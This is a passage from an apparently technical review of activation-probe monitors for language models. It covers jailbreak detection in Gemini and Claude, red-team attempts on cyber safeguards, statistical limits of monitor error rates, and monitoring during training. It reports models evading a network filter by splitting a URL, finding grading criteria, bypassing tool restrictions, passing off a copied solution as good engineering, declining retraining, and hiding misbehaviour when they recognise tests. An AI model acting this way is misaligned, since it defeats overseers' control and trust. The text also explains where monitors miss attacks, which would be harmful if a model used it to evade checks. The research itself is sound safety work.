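Taking a maximum has the opposite risk, because a long harmless prompt has many more passages that could score too high. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 0.1 percent for a prompt with 1,000 windows and 59 percent for one with 900,000. One variant, which adds up the highest token scores from 20 learned scoring rules, flagged 1.1 percent of ordinary short prompts and 82 percent of ordinary long ones. Another takes the peak of a moving average,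 a method Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had proposed in 2025 for long inputs. It missed under 2 percent of long attacks but flagged 14 percent of ordinary long prompts.

An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3 percent of long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

The researchers found and fixed this fault by testing long prompts and understanding how the probe combines token scores, without needing to know what the probe reads inside Gemini. This supports the behavioral-readout view, provided that someone thinks of the right test.

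The selected probe still missed 42 percent of attacks hidden in a story. Its overall error was only 2.6 percent because the measure the researchers used to compare probes counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but the error rates in the table come from labeled test sets, and rates in live traffic may differ.

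### Passing some cases to a language model

Like McKenzie and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues passed a probe's uncertain cases to a language model, which costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as the probe. Their system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between.

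The system had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone when it sent 8 percent of prompts to Flash. Kramár and colleagues also report a combination that beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Anthropic uses a related design in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of trusted partners can use, but Fable 5 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards, including one against cyberattacks. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier to determine whether to block the conversation. When it blocks one in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude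 Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic modeled this design on its earlier safeguards, called constitutional classifiers.

To train the cyber safeguards, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers, AI systems that try to get past the safeguards. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks by AI agents because such tasks make large-scale abuse possible.

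The two stages multiply:

share of attacks blocked = share the probe flags × share of flagged attacks the classifier blocks

The same formula applies to harmless requests. Suppose the probe flags 99 percent of attacks and 5 percent of harmless requests, and the classifier blocks 95 percent of the flagged attacks and 2 percent of the flagged harmless requests. The system blocks about 94 percent of attacks and 0.1 percent of harmless requests. A probe that raises many false alarms can therefore be a good first stage, as long as it misses very few attacks.

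The classifier can't correct the probe's misses because it never receives those conversations. Google's design has the same limit when the probe's score is below the lower threshold. It also lets the probe alone classify a prompt as an attack when the score is high enough, while Anthropic's design always runs the classifier first.

### Attacks on Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic and several outside groups tried to break Fable 5's cyber safeguards. In an internal test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete short cyberattack tasks and could go back and try again after being blocked. It succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and its default safeguards.

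In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on one task, but no universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all cyberattack tasks. Participants couldn't use highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a determined attacker could do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete one. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, found a method that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, and needed five days to adapt it to the final version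 of the safeguards.

A third group, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. It found that the safeguards detected a broader pattern of activity as well as risky keywords. This is some evidence that the probe doesn't just count keywords, but the language-model classifier may have been the only part able to detect the pattern. All of these tests involved the probe, the classifier and the model's refusals together, so they don't show how well the probe performed on its own.

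Alerts can also come late in a task. In a benchmark where Mythos 5 built exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser, Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average in ordinary use. The company set them cautiously so it could release the model quickly, and says they sometimes catch harmless requests. The figure covers all the safeguards and doesn't separate correct alerts from false ones, so it measures the burden on users better than it measures accuracy. Anthropic has continued to offer two versions of one model. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organizations doing beneficial work in these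 fields can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

### Watching a model during training

Developers can also use internal monitors to find problems before release. Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results.

The researchers started with a list of concerns, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behavior, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated process created pairs of contrasting texts for each concern, and they used the pairs to find SAE features that responded to it. They added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

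The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1 percent relative to a comparison set. A system built on Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character. After another filter for worrying behavior, people read the most concerning clusters.

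The 99th-percentile rule measures how unusual a transcript is, not how likely it is to contain misbehavior. Each feature would flag 1 percent of the comparison set even if none of those transcripts contained anything wrong. The flags also accumulate as researchers add features. With 20 independent features, the share of such transcripts with at least one flag would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

The later steps therefore do much of the work of separating real problems from false alarms.

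The process found real problems. A feature labeled "strategic manipulation" flagged a transcript in which the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. In another transcript, the model was supposed to work in a web browser but opened the computer's application finder to run commands directly.

A third case revealed a fault in the training setup. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had removed the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered this workaround. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral.

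Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that the monitors had found but, as mentioned earlier, never used the features as a direct training signal.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced the features with trained probes and ran them on every transcript for most of the later stages of training. A probe for the emotion "feeling bored" flagged a coding task in which the model found the finished solution in the project's history, used it, and then presented its choices as good engineering. An alert can thus be useful even when the monitor's label has little to do with the problem, which complicates trusting a monitor because of its label. This is only one case, and it doesn't show that boredom is a reliable sign of reward hacking.

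### Turning activations into text

A probe gives a score but no reason for it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, one language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The training goal is to make the rebuilt activation match the original as closely as possible.

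A description must contain real information about the activation for the reconstruction to work, but it can also contain false details. Training does little to discourage those that don't make the reconstruction worse. Anthropic warns that its verbalizer may confabulate, for example by inventing specific details of the context. But it considers the consistent appearance of a concept, especially across several tokens, solid evidence that the activations represent that concept.

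Anthropic used the verbalizer on transcripts that its probes had flagged in Mythos 5. In one test, the model had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, and it then split the web address into fragments the filter wouldn't recognize. The verbalizer described the fragments as a trick to get around the filter. The command itself supports this interpretation, so the evidence of evasion doesn't depend on the verbalizer.

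Other descriptions are harder to interpret. When a simulated user asked Mythos 5 to consent to retraining, the model calmly declined and said it wouldn't sabotage anything. The verbalizer's descriptions of the same passage included "weighing sabotage". The whole conversation was about the model's autonomy and its objections to retraining, so the activations could represent sabotage without the model intending it. Anthropic advises against treating these descriptions as a reliable record of the model's thoughts.

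### When two internal monitors disagree

Anthropic compared a probe with the verbalizer for detecting evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. The probe was a mean-difference direction, computed from positive examples that explicitly stated that the situation was a test and negative examples that described the same situation without stating this. Anthropic then looked for evaluation awareness in transcripts of simulated conversations designed to reveal bad behavior.

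The verbalizer's descriptions, together with the model's own text, showed awareness in 7.6 percent of the model's turns, and in most of these the model's own text did not mention it. Another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns. But the probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results.

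The probe's training data may explain the disagreement. Its positive examples explicitly mentioned testing, but the researchers had removed conversations whose setup mentioned evaluation or monitoring, so the probe had to detect suspicion that was not stated. The verbalizer could also have been wrong, and neither method gives a known correct answer for checking the other. Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged.

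For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared a combination of three probes, the verbalizer, and the model's answer when asked directly how likely the conversation was to be a test. All three measurements distinguished tests from real use and gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but the correlations between them were small.

These results are less contradictory than they appear, because Anthropic calculated the correlations only across test transcripts. Suppose two measurements each score every test 10 points higher than real use, and otherwise vary only by independent noise of about 1 point. Both separate tests from real use almost perfectly, but their correlation across the tests alone is zero. Measurements with small correlations can therefore still detect tests in general, but it's unsafe to rely on one of them to decide which test transcripts show the most awareness.

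The methods also disagreed about some tests based on real coding sessions, which is harder to explain this way. The probes' scores on these tests were comparable to those on actual sessions, but the verbalizer and the direct question indicated markedly more awareness on the tests. A developer would therefore judge the tests realistic enough from the probes but not from the verbalizer. The direct question may exaggerate the problem, because being asked can itself make the model suspicious. Anthropic says the three methods may capture different aspects of awareness, or some may be noisy or flawed.

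One of the three probes came from a single pair of sentences, one about an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and one about an AI having a conversation. Steering experiments suggest that the probe's direction also affects how conversational and friendly the model is, so the probe may partly measure tone.

The two methods agreed better on a related question, whether Mythos 5 was aware during training that its work would be graded. In the coding tasks where the verbalizer most often found this awareness, probe scores were higher on the transcripts it flagged. Anthropic tried to measure this awareness with SAE features but couldn't. The dictionary may have lacked the right features, or the labeling method may have failed to recognize them. This fits the earlier evidence that labeled examples can help a probe detect a signal that a general dictionary doesn't capture.

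### Cases that every monitor misses

A deployed monitor's records show what it costs, how many alerts it raises and, after human review, how many of those alerts are correct, but not how many cases it missed, because a missed case looks like ordinary use.

A second monitor can help, but only if it fails on different cases. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 cases from monitor A and 60 from monitor B, with 48 cases flagged by both. If the two monitors' errors are independent, A's detection rate among B's cases is also its rate overall:

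48 / 60 = 80 percent

Monitor A found 48 of the 60 cases that monitor B found, or 80%. If A also found 80% of all cases, then the 80 it found imply a total of 80 / 0.8 = 100. Together the monitors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92, so both missed an estimated 8. If there were also 100 cases of a kind that neither monitor can detect, the records would be the same, but the estimate of 8 missed cases would be too low by 100.

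Two probes trained on the same examples and applied to the same layer are especially likely to share a blind spot. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, or a person who reviews a random sample of sessions without alerts, is more likely to find cases the probes miss. When misuse is rare, though, a reviewer has to read many random sessions to find one case, and may still miss a well-hidden deception.

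Red-teaming can measure how often the system misses attacks, because the testers know which sessions contain them, but it only covers attacks the testers thought of. Anthropic faces a similar limit in studying evaluation awareness, because it has no reliable supply of real high-stakes conversations to compare with its high-stakes tests. It therefore can't tell whether the model would suspect a test just as much in a real emergency. If it would, the tests are more representative than they seem.

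### Rounding errors between servers

A developer usually fits a probe once and then runs it on whatever hardware is available. The same model can produce slightly different activations on different servers, because computers round when they add many numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. That order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Number formats with fewer digits round more coarsely.

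In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes for sentiment and spam in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on activations computed with one batch size and number format, then tested on activations computed with others. When the probes read the prompt, only 0.076 percent of individual verdicts changed, and accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points.

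When the probes read text that the models were generating, 2.8 percent of verdicts changed, mostly because the models had written different text. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token (a word or piece of a word) in 2.1 percent of cases and the twentieth in 25 percent. Verdicts changed in 12.9 percent of cases where the tokens differed and in at most 0.15 percent where they matched.

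A monitor that reads user requests should give nearly the same results on different servers, if larger models behave like smaller ones. A monitor of generated text may give a different verdict when an investigator reruns a conversation, because the model writes something else. To reproduce an alert, a developer should save the original output and run it through the model again instead of generating a new answer.

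Average accuracy is a poor way to detect such changes. If ten correct verdicts become wrong and ten wrong ones become correct, accuracy stays the same although twenty verdicts changed. In Khatri's tests, accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. He also had to exclude one model in one number format, because some of its activations exceeded the largest number the format can represent, which left values that no probe could have used.

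### Changing the model

Further training can change a model much more than rounding does. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview before and after the later stages of training and found that cheating on tasks and taking unrequested actions had become more common, while deception and destructive actions had become somewhat less common. It couldn't trace these changes to particular features, partly because of the shift in the features' effects mentioned earlier, and partly because a feature's effect on behavior had no clear relation to how much its activity had risen or fallen. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands sometimes explained more, because it found examples that had directly rewarded the behavior.

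After such a change, updating a monitor's measured error rate is usually simpler than updating an account of what its features do. The developer can remeasure the error rate by running the same labeled examples through the new version. Updating the account requires new steering or ablation experiments, and the results may no longer fit the old explanation.

A completely different model creates another problem, because the coordinates of its activations have no fixed relation to those of the old one. The two models may not even have the same number of coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each text through its relation to a shared set of reference texts, called anchors. They join a model's activations from all layers into one long vector g and compute the angle between a new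 text x and each anchor a:

angle(x, a) = arccos[ g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) ]

With 600 anchors, every text becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on these lists from one model can then run on another model without labeled examples from it.

On average, these probes kept at least 85 percent of their AUROC above 0.5 when moved to another model. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.90, that means at least

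0.5 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.84

On one dataset for detecting unsafe answers, a probe trained and used on the same model scored 0.949. Probes moved from other models scored 0.864, even when the researchers chose the source model most likely to transfer well. This raised the chance of wrongly rating a safe answer as less safe than an unsafe one from about 5 percent to about 14 percent. Probes sometimes failed to transfer even when a new probe could easily detect the same property in the target model.

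The method is most useful when a developer has no labels for the new model or wants a first check before collecting them. It also held up better than ordinary probes after a model update. A developer who still has the original labeled examples can fit a new probe instead. Anthropic did this for its public competition, using the same training data for the probes in Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

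## How test results convert into assurance, with worked numbers

A test usually gives only an AUROC and some error rates on a few hundred examples. To turn these into assurance, a developer has to choose a threshold, know roughly how rare the bad cases are, and judge how well the test examples represent the cases the monitor will be used on.

### From AUROC to a detection rate

A simple model of the scores gives a first estimate. Suppose the scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of bad cases have the same spread around a higher mean d. The difference between a random bad score and a random harmless one is then normal with mean d and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

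AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For an AUROC of 0.95, d/√2 must be 1.645, which makes d = 2.326.

For a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the threshold must be at 2.326, because 1 percent of a standard normal distribution lies above that value. This happens to be the average score of the bad cases as well, so the monitor catches half of them. For a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the threshold rises to 3.090 and the detection rate is

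1 − Φ(3.090 − 2.326) = 1 − Φ(0.764) ≈ 22 percent

The same calculation gives these detection rates for other values:

| AUROC | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

Real scores can depart from the normal model in the extreme tail, where the threshold has to be. For the AgentDecept probe, which has an AUROC of 0.979, the normal model predicts 71 percent detection at a 1 percent false-positive rate, but the probe's actual detection rate was 19 percent. The LessWrong post *PSA* therefore recommends that researchers report detection at false-positive rates of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent.

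A probe with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained one refusal probe in the usual way and another to do well at low false-positive rates. The second had a lower AUROC (0.918 against 0.934), but at a threshold set for at most 10 percent false positives, it caught more refusals (81 against 78 percent) and raised fewer false alarms. The result is exploratory, and a similar attempt with a 5 percent limit made detection much worse.

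### From a detection rate to useful alerts

Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95 percent of bad sessions and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Under the normal model, that takes an AUROC of about 0.9975. A million sessions include 100 bad ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. The share of alerts that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 percent

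Catching more bad sessions would barely raise the share of flagged sessions that are bad. Even if the monitor caught all 100, the share would be only 1 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to almost 9 percent.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) does this calculation for a small computer network with a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The paper also cites studies of industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its alerts are false.

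A second check can remove most of the false alerts. If a language model confirms 90 percent of the real alerts and 2 percent of the false ones, about 86 real alerts and 200 false ones remain, so 30 percent of the remaining alerts are real. But overall detection falls from 95 to 85.5 percent.

The 2 percent has to be measured on harmless sessions that the first monitor flagged. These look the most like bad sessions, so the second check will probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. If it confirmed 20 percent of the false alerts, only 4 percent of the remaining alerts would be real.

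McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes detected far more high-stakes messages at false-positive rates of 20 to 40 percent, rates that are acceptable for a first stage. But even a 20 percent rate would send about 200,000 of the million sessions to the second stage.

All these rates must refer to the same unit, because false alarms accumulate over the turns of a session. A false alarm rate of 1 percent per turn becomes about 15 percent per session of 16 independent turns. If the turns aren't independent, the session rate can be anywhere from 1 to 16 percent.

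### From a test sample to a bound

If a monitor catches all 300 independent positive cases in a test, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that it misses at most about 1 percent of such cases. With a true miss rate of m, the chance of no misses in 300 cases is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when m is 0.99 percent and is smaller for any higher m. One miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

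In general, to show that an error rate is at most α with confidence 1 − δ, a developer needs at least

n = log δ / log(1 − α)

cases without an error. At 95 percent confidence, that is 59 cases for a bound of 5 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. The last figure may be out of reach for a behavior like deception, for which true labels are hard to get.

The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 positives are ten rewordings each of 30 scenarios, and the monitor always gets all ten right or all ten wrong, the test has only 30 independent cases and the bound is 9.5 percent. Overlap with the training data is also a problem. Gao found 207 of one published benchmark's 969 test requests in the training set.

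The same formula applies to false alarms, with harmless cases in place of positive ones. Gao used 69 harmless cases to set a threshold for a monitor that combined a probe with a word-based classifier to detect high-stakes messages. To be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate was at most 5 percent, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest of the 69 scores. This was stricter than necessary, since the false-positive rate on the test set was 0.7 percent. At that threshold, the monitor caught 64 percent of high-stakes messages, despite an AUROC of 0.957. With more harmless cases, Gao could have set a lower threshold and caught more of these messages.

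Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a weaker guarantee that needs less data. It limits the false-positive rate on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, and requires

(n/(n + 1)) × observed rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target

Nineteen harmless cases are enough for a target false alarm rate of 5 percent if none of them sets off an alarm. But a developer may draw an unlucky set, and the rate in use may then be well above the target. The method works with any safety score and can limit missed detections instead of false alarms.

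*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) points out that a limit on false alarms doesn't limit misses. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, false alarms stayed within the target on two sets of harmful conversations. Detection was close to 100 percent on the set that resembled the underlying classifier's training data, but stayed below 80 percent on the other.

With too little data, the only safe threshold may be one that never raises an alarm. Gao had 23 independent harmless cases for a monitor of a web-browsing agent, but bounding the false-positive rate at even 10 percent requires 29. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, and Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) reports a similar problem with signals, including a probe, used to decide which of a model's chains of reasoning to accept.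 Its method needed 104 error-free examples above the threshold to certify an error rate of 5 percent, but four of its seven calibration sets had fewer than 104 examples in total.

These bounds all assume that the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Gao tested this assumption with a probe that predicts whether an agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. With 100 harmless calibration cases, the false-positive rate should have been at most 8.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence. On new tasks it was 18.7 percent (14 of 75 cases). If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate at least that high would have been about 0.2 percent.

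### Cases of an untested kind

To include distribution shift in the miss rate, let u be the share of real bad cases that belong to kinds the test didn't contain. Let m be the miss rate on tested kinds and m′ the miss rate on untested ones. Then

total miss rate = (1 − u) × m + u × m′

Suppose the developer has shown that m is at most 1 percent, but 10 percent of real cases are of an untested kind that the monitor always misses. The total can then reach

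0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 percent

Ten times as many test cases of the known kinds could lower m to 0.1 percent, but the total would still be 10.1 percent. The 95 percent confidence also applies only to m, because a sample with no cases of a given kind gives no information about how common that kind is.

The assumption that a monitor could miss nearly all attacks of a new kind is plausible. Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe missed 99.1 percent of long attacks and 13.7 percent of short ones. If a tenth of real attacks were long and the rest short, it would miss 22 percent overall. A developer who has separate error rates for each kind of input can redo this calculation for any expected mix of traffic.

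Estimating m′ is easier than estimating u. A developer can leave each known kind out of training in turn, as Checkervarty did, and measure how many of its cases the probe misses. The result is a reasonable guess at m′ for an unknown kind that resembles the known ones. No similar procedure works for u, which depends on what users and models will do. If attackers learn which kind the monitor misses, they can raise u.

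### Two monitors together

If monitor A misses 5 percent of bad cases and monitor B misses 10 percent, and their errors are independent, both miss

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent

If B also misses every case that A misses, the figure is 5 percent and B adds nothing.

Independence is unlikely even between monitors that separate teams build, because some cases are harder for everyone. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain this for safety-critical software. They write the chance that both systems fail as the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of the difficulty that each case poses for them. Suppose 10 percent of bad cases are hard. Monitor A misses 41 percent of the hard cases and 1 percent of the easy ones, which is 5 percent overall. Monitor B misses 82 percent and 2 percent, or 10 percent overall. Even if their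 errors are independent within each group, both miss

0.1 × 0.41 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 3.4 percent

which is almost seven times the 0.5 percent that simple multiplication gives.

Two probes on the same activations share sources of error besides difficult cases. If the model's activation hardly differs between a particular lie and an honest answer, neither probe can detect that lie. Probes trained on the same examples also tend to learn the same surface cues and inherit the same wrong labels.

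*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) takes a more optimistic view. It trained ten probes on different subsets of one dataset and found that their weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, which it interprets as a sign that the probes are less likely to fail together. But different weights can produce nearly the same scores. Take three perpendicular directions in activation space and two probes with weights (1, √3, 0) and (1, 0, √3) along them. Their cosine similarity is 1/4. If the activations of bad cases vary independently along the three directions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along each of the others, the correlation between the two scores is

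100 / (100 + 3) ≈ 0.97

If scores are normally distributed and the thresholds give the two probes miss rates of 5 and 10 percent, about 4.9 percent of the cases would get past both probes. Developers should therefore compare probes by their errors on labeled cases, not by their weights.

Studies of language models as judges give some idea of how large the dependence can be. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models, and 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges built from one model with different random seeds. For two monitors with miss rates p and q and an error correlation of ρ, the share of cases that both miss is

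pq + ρ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

If two monitors have miss rates of 5 and 10 percent and their misses have a correlation of 0.24, both will miss the same case 2.1 percent of the time. With the correlations for the two related judges, that figure is about 3 percent. These correlations come from judges of answer quality, so they only suggest what a pair of safety monitors might do.

Agents that share a model can fail together even more often. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), one agent handed work to another in 18,000 tasks. When both ran on the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the tasks in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened this association, but whether that model came from another vendor made no significant difference. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise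 found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the judge it was compared with.

A monitor that reads text may be a better complement to a probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a language model improved results even when the model alone did worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different errors. A developer can avoid assumptions about how those errors are related by running both monitors on the same labeled cases and counting the cases that both miss. To be 95 percent confident that they jointly miss at most 0.5 percent of positive cases, the developer needs 598 positive cases with no joint miss.

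### What a mechanistic explanation could change

Some inputs to these formulas don't depend on how the monitor works. With a mechanistic explanation, a developer would still have to estimate how rare bad sessions are, correct wrong labels, measure the false-positive rate at a given threshold, and test 299 cases to bound an error rate at 1 percent. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which classifies the evidence used to argue that an AI system is safe, lists mechanistic evidence separately from test results and from records of real operation.

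An explanation could reduce the untested share u. If researchers know that a monitor relies on a particular signal, they can look for bad cases in which that signal would be absent and add them to the test. Suppose this lowers u from 10 to 2 percent. With m at 1 percent and the remaining untested cases all missed, the total miss rate falls from 10.9 to about 3 percent, which no amount of testing on the known kinds could achieve. The explanation may be wrong, however. If there is a 20 percent chance that u is still 10 percent, the expected miss rate is

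0.8 × 2.98 + 0.2 × 10.9 ≈ 4.6 percent

An explanation could also improve estimates of how correlated two monitors' failures are. If both monitors read the output of the same component, a fault in that component would disable both, even if they had never failed together in a test. Evidence that they read separate components would lower the estimated chance of a joint failure, but the components could still fail on the same difficult cases.

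Littlewood and Rushby describe a situation in which multiplication is justified. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either a complex software system or a simple hard-wired one can shut down the reactor. Testing can show how often the complex system, A, fails. The simple system, B, may be open to such thorough analysis that assessors can give a probability that it has no design faults at all. Whether B is free of faults doesn't depend on which case comes up, so a case that is hard for A doesn't make a fault in B more likely. The chance that both fail is then at most about

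C + P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

where C covers problems common to both, such as a mistaken definition of what they should detect. If a probe misses 5 percent of cases, there is a 10 percent chance that its partner has a fault, and C is 1 percent, the bound is 1.5 percent.

The 10 percent here is the probability that the second monitor has any fault at all, not the share of cases it misses. A monitor that misses 10 percent of cases certainly has a fault, so the formula would show no benefit from adding it. To use the formula, a developer would need an explanation complete enough to make it plausible that the second monitor never misses a bad case of the kind it is responsible for, and researchers have no such explanation for deception.

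## The argument over whether validation can replace explanation

Two of the teams best placed to explain how models deceive have turned mainly to other work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced the change in December 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar one in December 2026. Their reasons make up much of the case for relying on validated readouts, although neither team considers a good test score sufficient.

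### Why two leading teams changed course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why DeepMind's interpretability team no longer makes reverse-engineering whole networks its main goal. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged its progress by their reconstruction error for a given number of active features. In hindsight, the team could not say how small the error had to be, or what an SAE with a given error was good for. It learned more from tasks with a clear outcome, such as testing whether SAE probes generalize better than plain ones.

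The team now tries to tie each project to a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. The task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher with a hypothesis about how a model works can predict what an intervention will do, then run the intervention to check the prediction.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had repaired the tests without fully understanding how the model recognizes them.

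Questions about mechanism come up even here. Nanda and colleagues point out that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behavior instead of uncovering it. They doubt that this happened, but the 8 percent figure is consistent with both explanations. Subtracting the vector in situations where the model doesn't suspect a test could help distinguish them. If misbehavior rises there too, subtracting the vector probably does more than remove suspicion. This test doesn't require tracing a circuit, but it does examine what the vector does inside the model, which no detection score could show.

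Anthropic's reasons have more to do with urgency. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to try to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these produce behavior, but now favors work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If text reveals less, developers will soon need monitors that read activations, whether or not anyone can explain how those monitors work.

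Urgency is a reason to use monitors that lack a mechanistic explanation, but it doesn't show that they work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Both teams keep part of the mechanistic program. Nanda and colleagues want reverse-engineering to remain one bet among many and still value sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal. Google DeepMind's companion post lists among its aims a "science of misalignment", or rigorous methods for finding out why a model took a harmful action. Anthropic's team continues its basic research on how models think and generalize, and it investigates the causes of misbehavior. These investigations, Lindsey notes, often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which a monitor's error rate can't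 show.

Much of the dispute over these posts is about how researchers should spend their time. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that major discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world. The post accepts that some of the field should work that way. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on a personal blog, says researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric, rather than combine the two. But DeepMind's harmful-request probe benefited from both, because feature labels exposed faults in its training data and test scores then showed that the plain probe was best.

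The DeepMind post gives the behavioral-readout view only limited support on the separate question of whether a developer should trust a particular monitor. It warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would do very well on a benchmark but fail on strategic deception. It recommends continually asking how the test could differ from the real goal and testing the detector on other distributions.

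### The hope of blocking attacks nobody has seen

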